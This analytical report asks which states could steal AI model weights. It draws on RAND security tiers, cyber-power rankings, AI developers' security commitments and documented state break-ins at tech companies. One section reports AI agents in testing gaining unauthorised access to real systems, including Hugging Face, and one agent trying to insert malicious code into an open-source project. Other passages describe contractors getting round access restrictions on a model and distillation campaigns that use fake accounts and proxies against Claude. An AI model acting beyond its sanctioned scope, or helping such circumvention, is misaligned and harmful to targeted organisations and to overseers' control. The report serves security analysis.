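RAND pairs each tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, and lists the measures a company would need to reach that level. The table gives a few of these measures.

| Level | What it should do | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts (OC1) | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
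| SL3 | Likely stop criminal gangs and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority state operations (OC5) | Storage with no connection to the outside world; eight layers |

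SL4 has to stop only most standard operations, and a determined state can try again. Suppose a company's defences stop nine out of ten, and a state makes ten attempts in a year, less than a tenth of what RAND thinks a top state can manage. If the attempts are independent:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%

The real chance would be lower, because later attempts meet the same defences and the company learns from earlier ones. Still, both the number of good operations a state can carry out and the quality of its best one matter.

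The upper levels are much less certain than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would be enough against everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for SL5 data centres, but it requires limited connectivity and fixed software.

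### What a top-tier operation needs, and what the rankings measure

RAND's experts also considered 38 methods that could help an attacker obtain model weights. They scored each method for each tier, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The next table pairs each of six methods with the closest measure in any of the national rankings.

| What the attacker needs | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Closest measure in a ranking |
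|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock of software flaws unknown to manufacturers | 2 | 4 | 5 | Belfer's counts of security firms and surveillance vendors, which are very indirect |
| Access through the target's suppliers | 4 | 5 | 5 | Belfer's high-tech exports |
| Employees who take bribes or cooperate | 4 | 4 | 5 | None |
| An agent who gets a job at the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| Leverage over the target organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
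| Access to networks with no internet connection | 2 | 2 | 4 | None, though IISS describes a case in prose |

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic defences, so a hardened AI developer should do better. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

By these scores, nine of the 38 methods are probably out of reach below OC4 but feasible at OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). Seven of the nine involve people, buildings or hardware, including placing an agent on the staff, getting past physical access controls and an armed break-in. Much of a state's advantage over a good criminal gang therefore lies outside hacking skill in the usual sense, and an index of cyber power has little reason to include it.

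The largest omission from the rankings is human agents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 20 experts considered how attackers might steal a company's research ideas rather than its weights. They consistently put human intelligence first among the threats. It matters more for ideas, which an employee can give away in conversation, than for weights, which take up terabytes, but an employee with access can help steal weights too. The IISS category for intelligence concerns what a state gathers through computer networks, and none of the rankings scores a state's ability to recruit engineers in San Francisco.

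The Belfer Center counts high-tech exports, a rough measure of supplier access, partly because a state may be able to spy through products it sells abroad. But Russia got into American government departments through software from SolarWinds, an American company, so a state doesn't need to make the products itself if it can compromise a supplier that the target trusts.

Evidence of long preparation is hard to find in any index. The Belfer Center scores the age of a state's cyber command, but a command gets the maximum score after five years, while attackers in RAND's top tier rely on access built up over decades. The command's age also doesn't show whether anyone has spent those years studying AI companies.

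Patience can even lower a state's position in a count of known operations, because the count omits any team that stays hidden. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If they are right, the incident databases contain mostly the work of lower tiers, and a ranking based on them is a poor measure of OC5 capability.

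An attacker must also be willing to risk its rare tools, since each use may expose them. RAND's scores reflect this because they depend on whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. The Belfer Center's intent score is the nearest equivalent, but it measures whether a government pursues broad objectives such as foreign intelligence. Whatever its score, a government could refuse to risk its best tools on an AI company, or decide that one company's weights were worth all of them.

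The indices mostly lack even basic figures on money and staff. The Belfer Center counts only military cyber staff, and the Cyber Arms Watch gives governments credit for publishing a cyber budget, regardless of its size.

### Which states can reach the top tier

RAND's definition of OC5 refers to "the world's most capable nation-states" without naming them or giving a number. The word "handful" in the definition refers to operations, not states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026, so the scale still doesn't list any countries.

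RAND gives figures that suggest the scale of three states' efforts. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US defence department had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

As a rough comparison with the tiers, running 100 OC4 operations at once would take 10,000 people and $1 billion at the tier's upper limits. The American budget is more than three times that amount, and China's alleged workforce is 17 times the required size. North Korea's money would pay for 40 to 80 such operations, which is below RAND's benchmark for a top cyber nation, but not drastically.

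An OC5 operation would be a much larger commitment for North Korea. At $1 billion over four years, it would cost $250 million a year, between about a third and two-thirds of what the country allegedly spends. North Korea could perhaps afford one if it gave up much of its other hacking. This arithmetic is crude because the North Korean figure goes back to a defector's account from 2015, and the American budget and Chinese head count include money and people that aren't available for break-ins.

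The United States and China very likely qualify, given this evidence and the Dutch judgement that China has probably caught up. Russia probably does too. Britain and Israel may have the expertise but could presumably sustain fewer operations of this size. These judgements do not come from a published RAND list, and the evidence supports a count of three qualifying states about as well as a count of six.

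A state may also be able to run an OC5 operation without planning one against an AI company. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, judges it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI labs with sophisticated espionage. That judgment concerns China's interest and doesn't establish the operations' tier.

### Which attackers Anthropic says it can stop

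The AI developer Anthropic has been unusually direct about which attackers it does and does not expect to stop. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that the test in its policy at the time was whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights.

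That month Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs and so is stricter about insiders.

The position had not changed much by August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new combinations of unknown flaws. Anthropic said no leading AI developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. It listed ten security controls but blacked out its caveats about six of them, so outsiders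 can't tell how well the controls work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers aim higher, with security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce expertise in biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company thinks it might fall behind if it met the requirements and its competitors did not, and that this would be bad for safety.

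The recommendation for automated research has a gap. Under it, developers should show that weight theft would not help even users "backed by top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. But RAND defines SL4 as security against the standard operations of such states, and SL5 as security against their top-priority operations. Stealing a model that could automate AI research is an obvious candidate for top priority.

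Anthropic is working on stronger defences. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run models in some of them soon. This work mostly measured how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it did not include comparable physical security. Anthropic has since added the physical security of data centres to a set of goals due by July 2027. Defending against states requires this because several of the methods that RAND reserves for them involve entering buildings.

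If ASL-3 is typical of the industry, the relevant group of states is much larger than the list of OC5 states or the top of any national ranking. A developer that does not claim to stop targeted state operations could lose its weights to an OC4 operation, and RAND thinks many intelligence agencies can run those.

### Buying tools, hiring people and relying on allies

A state with few hackers of its own can buy some of what it lacks. IISS noted that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich enough to buy cyber services abroad, and RAND points out that some effective tools are very cheap, including a $180 device that can give full remote control of a computer. But the buyer gets the tool without the preparation. An OC4 operation also needs people who know the target, a way to move through its network, and a replacement when the tool stops working.

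Hiring hackers would usually bring a state to OC3, since that tier includes world-renowned criminal gangs. To reach OC4 with contractors, a government would have to assemble about 100 of them from several professions and keep the project secret for a year. A rich state might manage this, and it would have advantages over the gang it hired because it can offer legal protection at home and may already have agents abroad.

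A state can compete with the top states more cheaply by recruiting one well-placed employee. RAND puts insiders in the same tier as criminal gangs because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, although an insider has much less money and expertise. North Korea already gets its workers hired by foreign companies under false names. Such a worker may never get access to model weights, but this method depends much less on national wealth than a large hacking operation does.

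Allies are the least useful route to stealing from an American AI developer. IISS gave the Netherlands and Germany credit for American help, but the United States would be very unlikely to help either of them do this, so a ranking that includes allied support overstates what they could do against American companies.

The developer's location also matters because a government may be able to intercept communications or enter buildings at home that it could not reach abroad. Even a state with mediocre hackers could therefore be a serious threat to a company inside its borders. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, but it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil.

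### Using AI in place of skilled staff

RAND measures operations partly by how many skilled people work on them, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individual hackers. Anthropic considers AI's ability to write attack code less dangerous than its ability to speed up every stage of an operation and let attackers do more with fewer resources.

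The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports cases with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. They involve propaganda, surveillance and weapons as well as hacking. The Florida broadcaster WDBO adds that spyware vendors were among the users, so a government that buys its tools may benefit from AI indirectly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but it has little reason to invent customers who abuse them.

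A state that uses Claude for hacking risks being watched and cut off by an American company. It can avoid this risk by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which showed a meaningful advance in offensive cyber capability in pre-release tests. The blogger gives no test scores to support this comparison. If the blogger is right, a government with moderately skilled hackers and enough computers can use a capable assistant without needing anyone's permission.

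The clearest evidence that AI agents can attack real organisations came from accidents. In July 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems. ai.rud.is reports that in separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, ten of 122 runs led to unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but it had picked the wrong project.

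These agents did some of the work of skilled hackers, but they had no spies, no suppliers under their control and no access gained in earlier decades. An OC5 operation also needs those, so the incidents are better evidence of what AI adds to the lower tiers than of what it adds to OC5.

### Whether AI narrows or widens the gap

AI could narrow the gap by supplying what weaker attackers lack most. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected in 2025 that AI models would increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. This should help a lower-ranked state more than a criminal gang, because the state already has legal cover, agents and the power to intercept communications at home, but may lack the hundred specialists. If AI can do the work of 80 of them, a country that no ranking places near the top could mount an OC4 operation.

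RAND's 2024 scores probably understate what amateurs can do. Its experts marked seven of the 38 methods as likely to change very rapidly, mainly attacks on AI systems themselves. They did not include the search for unknown software flaws, where RAND gave a single amateur at most a 20% chance of success. An amateur with access to a capable AI model would probably do better now.

The argument that AI widens the gap starts with states' unequal access to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic was using its "Model 2" heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic also restricted its Mythos 5 model to invited users. If a government can get such models before its rivals, through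 cooperation, legal pressure or theft, its hackers will have better assistance than anyone else's. Running thousands of agents also takes a lot of computing power, which favours the United States and China.

Strong states can also do more with the same model. An agent that searches stolen data is most useful to an intelligence service that has already stolen a lot of it, and an agent that finds flaws in a company's software helps most when the service has access to the company. AI would then increase the advantages these states have rather than replace them.

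This argument depends heavily on how long a restricted model stays out of reach. OpenAI released Astra models within months, and if GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, restricting Mythos 5 denies rival governments very little. People can also get around restrictions. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, another restricted model, for about two weeks. The contractors were not a foreign intelligence service, and they did not access the weights.

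Both views can be right about different tiers. AI probably lets more states run OC3 and OC4 operations, because people and tools are a large part of what those operations need. It does much less for a state that wants to run an OC5 operation but lacks well-placed agents, footholds from earlier decades and a stock of secrets about its target. The top states may pull further ahead at OC5. But for an AI developer whose defences are not meant to stop targeted state operations, the larger number of OC4 attackers is the more immediate problem.

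## Which states have broken into well-defended technology companies

No company or government appears to have publicly accused a state of stealing the weights of a leading AI model. But states have broken into many large technology and security companies. Like AI developers, these companies own valuable files, employ professional security teams and expect foreign governments to target them. If the rankings measure the skill needed to steal from such companies, the states near the top should have done so more often than lower-ranked states.

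Even a company with thousands of security staff has suppliers and forgotten test systems, and several of the hackers described here got in through those. A break-in at a strong defender therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers beat its best defences. AI developers have similar weak points, so the cases are useful evidence, but they may overstate how well the same hackers would do against a company that had fixed those weaknesses.

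### China

In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack from China the previous month and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Security researchers dated the start of the wider campaign to mid-2009, so the attackers may have gone unnoticed for about half a year. The New York Times reported that they had taken software from the system that controls passwords for most of Google's services. Google did not blame the Chinese government. A leaked American diplomatic cable attributed the attack to China's leadership, but it relied on a single Chinese contact.

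The evidence against the Chinese state is stronger for the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud. Starting in May, hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department noticed after about a month, before Microsoft did. Microsoft attributed the operation to a group based in China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that the group was affiliated with the Chinese state, which denied it.

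The hackers used a digital key that let them pass as legitimate users, and Microsoft never established how they got it. Such a key is probably the closest thing in the public record to model weights, since it is a secret file that very few people should be able to reach. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, so the theft is also evidence that even a rich company can protect such an important secret badly.

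According to the board, investigators have linked the group to the Google break-in and to a 2011 theft from RSA, a company whose login devices protected American defence contractors. In 2012, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly blamed China for the RSA theft. If the link is correct, some of the same people have been breaking into well-defended organisations for 14 years.

F5, an American company whose equipment manages and protects network traffic, disclosed in October 2025 that a state had kept long-term access to its systems. The hackers copied part of the source code of its main product and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the breach in August 2025. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been in its systems for at least a year and that people familiar with the investigation blamed China. F5 has not named the state, so this attribution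 is weaker than the one for Microsoft, but it fits the Chinese interest in network devices that CSIS describes.

Little information is available about failed break-ins, but Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, and had succeeded in only a few cases.

### Russia

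The SolarWinds operation got Russia's foreign intelligence service into American government departments and also reached technology companies. In March 2020, the hackers began sending out SolarWinds updates containing their code, and nobody raised the alarm until December. About 18,000 customers received an infected update, and the White House later counted about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to exploit.

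The victims included FireEye, one of the best-known security companies in the world, which lost the tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye also discovered the operation. The hackers downloaded parts of the source code for three Microsoft products. The American government formally blamed the Russian service in April 2021, and Britain agreed, which makes this one of the firmest attributions on record. But Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said its own software had blocked the attackers on one of its SolarWinds servers.

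Microsoft lost data to the same service again in late November 2023. The hackers got in through an old test account and read the email of senior executives, lawyers and security staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected them after about seven weeks and identified them itself. In March 2024 it said they had used what they stole to reach some of its source code and were still trying to get further. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a maker of business computers, reported that the group had been reading some of its staff's email since May 2023, which the company learned in December.

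The Russian service was persistent as well as skilled, since it returned to a company that already knew its methods. Stealing emails and source code is easier to hide than copying a large model. If an average email with attachments is 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 emails stolen from the State Department come to about 6 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model is about 170 times as large. None of the confirmed Chinese or Russian cases shows that hackers can move that much data out of a company that is watching for it.

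### North Korea

The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. The hackers took over a computer belonging to a developer at one of Bybit's suppliers, probably by tricking its owner, and waited 17 days. Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer. Bybit noticed almost immediately, but the hackers had already moved the money and no longer needed to stay hidden.

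In 2022 North Korean hackers stole about $620 million from a network run by the game developer Sky Mavis, reportedly after offering one of its engineers a fake job. The company took six days to notice. Both thefts seem to have depended on deceiving someone inside the firm or at a supplier. Neither firm had security resources comparable to Google's, though both had strong reasons to protect the money.

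North Korea's efforts to get its workers hired abroad have had mixed results. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to spot deception, hired a North Korean under a false identity in 2024. It caught the new employee within hours of the first suspicious activity and said it had lost no data. In 2025 the US Department of Justice described schemes that had placed North Korean workers at more than 100 American companies. One of them, a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, lost controlled technical data. Amazon said it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants in under two years.

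### The United States, Britain and Israel

Most of the evidence about American and British operations comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2013 they identified GCHQ as the intruder at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company. Belgacom had discovered the breach that summer, about two years after it began. The hackers were after its international traffic, including data from roaming phones. Belgian newspapers reported in 2018 that federal prosecutors' confidential findings also pointed to GCHQ, but nobody stood trial, and the British government has never confirmed its part.

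The documents also describe an NSA operation against Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker. According to The New York Times and Der Spiegel, the agency had reached servers at Huawei's headquarters by 2010 and copied source code and a customer list. It is unclear how long the access lasted. Huawei is a good comparison for an AI developer because it was a large technology company that a foreign government regarded as strategically important.

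A third case is Gemalto, a SIM card maker. According to leaked documents, GCHQ and the NSA stole huge numbers of the keys that protect phone calls. After an internal inquiry, Gemalto agreed that the two agencies were probably behind intrusions it noticed in 2010, which makes the attribution fairly firm. But it said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

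The main case attributed to Israel is the break-in at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky announced in June 2015 that it had found intruders who had been in its network for months and were interested in its research on state hackers. It did not name a state. Two years later The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Israeli intelligence had been inside since 2014 and had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. Breaking into a company that tracks state hackers is impressive, but the attribution to Israel depends on those officials.

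Spyware also infected the iPhones of Kaspersky employees, as the company disclosed in 2023. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the spyware could collect recordings, photographs and locations. Russia's security service accused the NSA of the operation and Apple of helping. Apple denied helping, Kaspersky named no culprit, and Russia published no convincing evidence. The operation took great skill and went unnoticed for up to four years, but it is weak evidence of any particular state's ability because it has not been reliably attributed.

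### States with little or nothing on record

The most relevant case for Iran is the breach of Citrix, an American software company. Intruders were in its network from October 2018 to March 2019 and took business documents and personal data. Citrix learned of them from the FBI. Resecurity, a small security firm, blamed a group linked to Iran, but neither Citrix nor the American government has publicly confirmed this.

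French police, working with the Dutch, broke into EncroChat, a seller of encrypted phones, in 2020 and read its users' messages for about two months. EncroChat's servers were in France, where the police had legal powers over them. The Dutch also got into the networks of Russian intelligence hackers, a hard target but not a company. German broadcasters reported in 2019 that a group with suspected ties to Vietnam had entered the networks of the carmakers BMW and Hyundai. There seem to be no public, firmly attributed break-ins at large technology companies by Brazil, Singapore, Spain, Malaysia, Australia or Canada.

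### Reported attempts on AI developers

Most known attempts on AI developers have involved insiders rather than remote break-ins. In one exception, OpenAI said in 2024 that a group it suspected was based in China had sent its employees malicious emails. OpenAI's systems blocked those sent to company addresses. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message forum and copied discussions of its technology. The company believed the hacker was a private individual and said they had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

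A Google engineer copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and data centres the company uses for AI, starting in May 2022. Google discovered this only in late 2023. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, in this case China's. He was also starting an AI company in China, so he looks more like an employee acting on his own initiative than an agent the Chinese government had planted.

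The most serious allegation against a state concerns a hidden recording device at OpenAI. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device around September 30, 2026, behind a television in a San Francisco executive conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an engineer from Saudi Arabia who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

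Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had Saudi backing. Kanchwala's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* reports that their filing cites contact with a member of the royal family. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* adds that a Saudi military official allegedly paid for the engineer's wife and infant son to fly home. Prosecutors made these allegations while asking a judge to keep the engineer in custody as a flight risk, and said more charges were possible, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). The engineer was originally charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a government, and has not been convicted.

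Saudi Arabia has a history of using insiders. In 2015 a Twitter engineer looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi officials, then left for Saudi Arabia. In 2022 an American jury convicted another former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent. No national ranking puts Saudi Arabia near the top, but it may have come closer to accessing an AI company's executive discussions than several states that rank far higher.

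Chinese intelligence has reportedly tried a similar route at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) cites US officials who say that the chief executive was romantically involved with the alleged spy. *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board is investigating whether the relationship compromised any secrets. Until the board reports its findings, the case is evidence only of an attempt.

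AI companies have responded by watching their own staff more closely. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles. Anthropic told investors it expects to "continue to be targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

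Chinese companies have copied some of the abilities of American models without breaking into the companies that make them. They send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the use of fake accounts and proxy networks to reach Claude.

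Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want these capabilities, but not that Chinese hackers can steal the weights. It may be slight evidence that they haven't stolen them, because companies with a stolen copy would have less need to send millions of questions. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, since sharing them widely could reveal the theft.

It is also doubtful that the leading developers are well defended. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises a Financial Times report of December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. RAND designed the third level to stop criminal gangs and insiders, so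 if Rosen is right, even some attackers less capable than the best state hackers might succeed.

### How the record compares with the rankings

Five states have reportedly hacked into at least one well-defended technology or security company: China, Russia, the United States, Britain and Israel. All five are in the top ten for foreign intelligence capability in the Belfer Center's 2022 ranking of 30 states. Five states picked at random from the 30 would all be in that top ten less than one time in 500. Only three of the five are in the top ten for destructive capability, and a random pick of five would include at least three of that top ten about 19% of the time.

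The intelligence ranking therefore fits the record much better, as expected if weight theft is a form of espionage. This is a weak test, though, because the index's attack counts probably include some of the same Chinese and Russian operations, and a list of the countries with the largest intelligence services might fit just as well. Singapore, ranked third, also has no such break-in on record.

The IISS tiers also fit this record fairly well. The five states are all in Tier One or Tier Two, and no Tier Three state has a firmly attributed case of quiet theft from a strong defender. In the Cyber Arms Watch, all five have the maximum perceived score, but so do Iran and North Korea. The record does not support the Belfer index's ranking of Iran fifth and Brazil ninth for destructive capability.

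### Why a clean record proves little

A state may have no cases on record because it can't break into strong companies, because it hasn't tried, or because nobody has caught it. For a state that has tried:

chance of no public case = (1 − chance that any one break-in becomes public)^(number of break-ins)

If a state has broken into five well-defended companies, and each break-in has a 60% chance of being publicly traced to that state, the chance that none of them is traced is about 1%. For a stealthier state with only a 10% chance of exposure per break-in, it is about 59%.

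Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that each state is equally likely to have made five such break-ins or none. After finding no public case, the analyst should put the probability of five break-ins at about 1% for the clumsy state and 37% for the stealthy one. A lack of public cases is therefore much weaker evidence that a state has made no break-ins when its hackers are hard to catch.

Without Snowden's leak, the public would probably know nothing about the NSA's operation against Huawei, and Belgacom's intruders might still be unidentified. Australia and Canada work closely with the agencies behind both operations, but no leak has revealed nearly as much about their own operations against companies. Their lack of known break-ins should count as weaker evidence of inability than Brazil's, because they have better access to advanced tools and expertise.

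### Ability and motive

A state that can steal from an AI developer may have little reason to, and the United States is the clearest example. Its government can buy access to American models, negotiate for it or use its legal powers over domestic companies. According to Mehta, US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break some encryption standards. The government evidently has ways of learning about sensitive work at these companies, and a secret break-in would add a serious political risk.

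Britain and Israel have fewer legal powers over American companies, but they can ask for cooperation, and being caught stealing from one could damage their alliance with the United States, which is their most important. This makes theft less likely, but not impossible. Belgium was Britain's NATO ally when GCHQ hacked Belgacom, and Israel recruited the American naval analyst Jonathan Pollard as a spy in the 1980s. The alleged Saudi bug would be a case of an American partner spying on an American company.

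China has a stronger motive to steal AI models than any of these states. Its companies compete directly with American developers, and many of the best models are not sold there. Russia has shown that it can break into well-defended technology companies, but its known thefts from Microsoft were mainly of government secrets and Microsoft's information about Russian hackers, and it has fewer computers to run a stolen model on. North Korea mostly steals for money, and model weights are harder to turn into cash than cryptocurrency, though it might still want a model that would help it steal more.

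The table below sorts states by ability alone. A state is listed as "shown able" if it has broken into large technology or security companies at least twice, and a government, the victim or leaked official documents have identified it as the attacker. "Plausibly able" covers states with a single such success, a success against a different kind of hard target, or a record that relies on insiders or deception. A state's place in the table does not mean that it could certainly steal model weights from a well-defended AI developer.

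| Group | State | Evidence for the placing | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown able | China | RSA in 2011 and Microsoft in 2023; probably Google and F5 | Microsoft's own errors made the 2023 theft much easier |
| Shown able | Russia | FireEye in 2020, Microsoft twice, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | It got in through a supplier in 2020 and a neglected account in 2023 |
| Shown able | United States | Huawei and Gemalto | The documents describe operations from around 2010, when defences were weaker |
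| Shown able | United Kingdom | Belgacom, and Gemalto with the United States | The cases are old, and American help makes Britain's own ability hard to judge |
| Plausibly able | Israel | Kaspersky in 2014–15 | Kaspersky was such a hard target that one success might justify the higher group, if the unnamed officials are right |
| Plausibly able | North Korea | Bybit, Sky Mavis and many false hires | It has no known quiet theft from a large technology company with strong defences |
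| Plausibly able | Netherlands | Access to Russian intelligence hackers' networks | The target was not a company, and one success may not be repeatable |
| Plausibly able | France | EncroChat in 2020 | The servers were on French soil |
| Plausibly able | Saudi Arabia | Insiders at Twitter; an alleged one at OpenAI | It has shown little hacking skill, and the OpenAI allegations are unproven |
| No public evidence | Iran | No confirmed break-in at a strong technology company | Resecurity blamed a group linked to Iran for the Citrix break-in |
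| No public evidence | Australia, Canada | No known case | They work closely with American and British agencies, and their operations may simply be well hidden |
| No public evidence | Vietnam | Only reported break-ins at carmakers | BMW and Hyundai are large companies with valuable secrets to protect |
| No public evidence | Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Spain | No known case, despite some high Belfer rankings | Few analysts look for their operations, and a rich state such as Singapore could buy tools |
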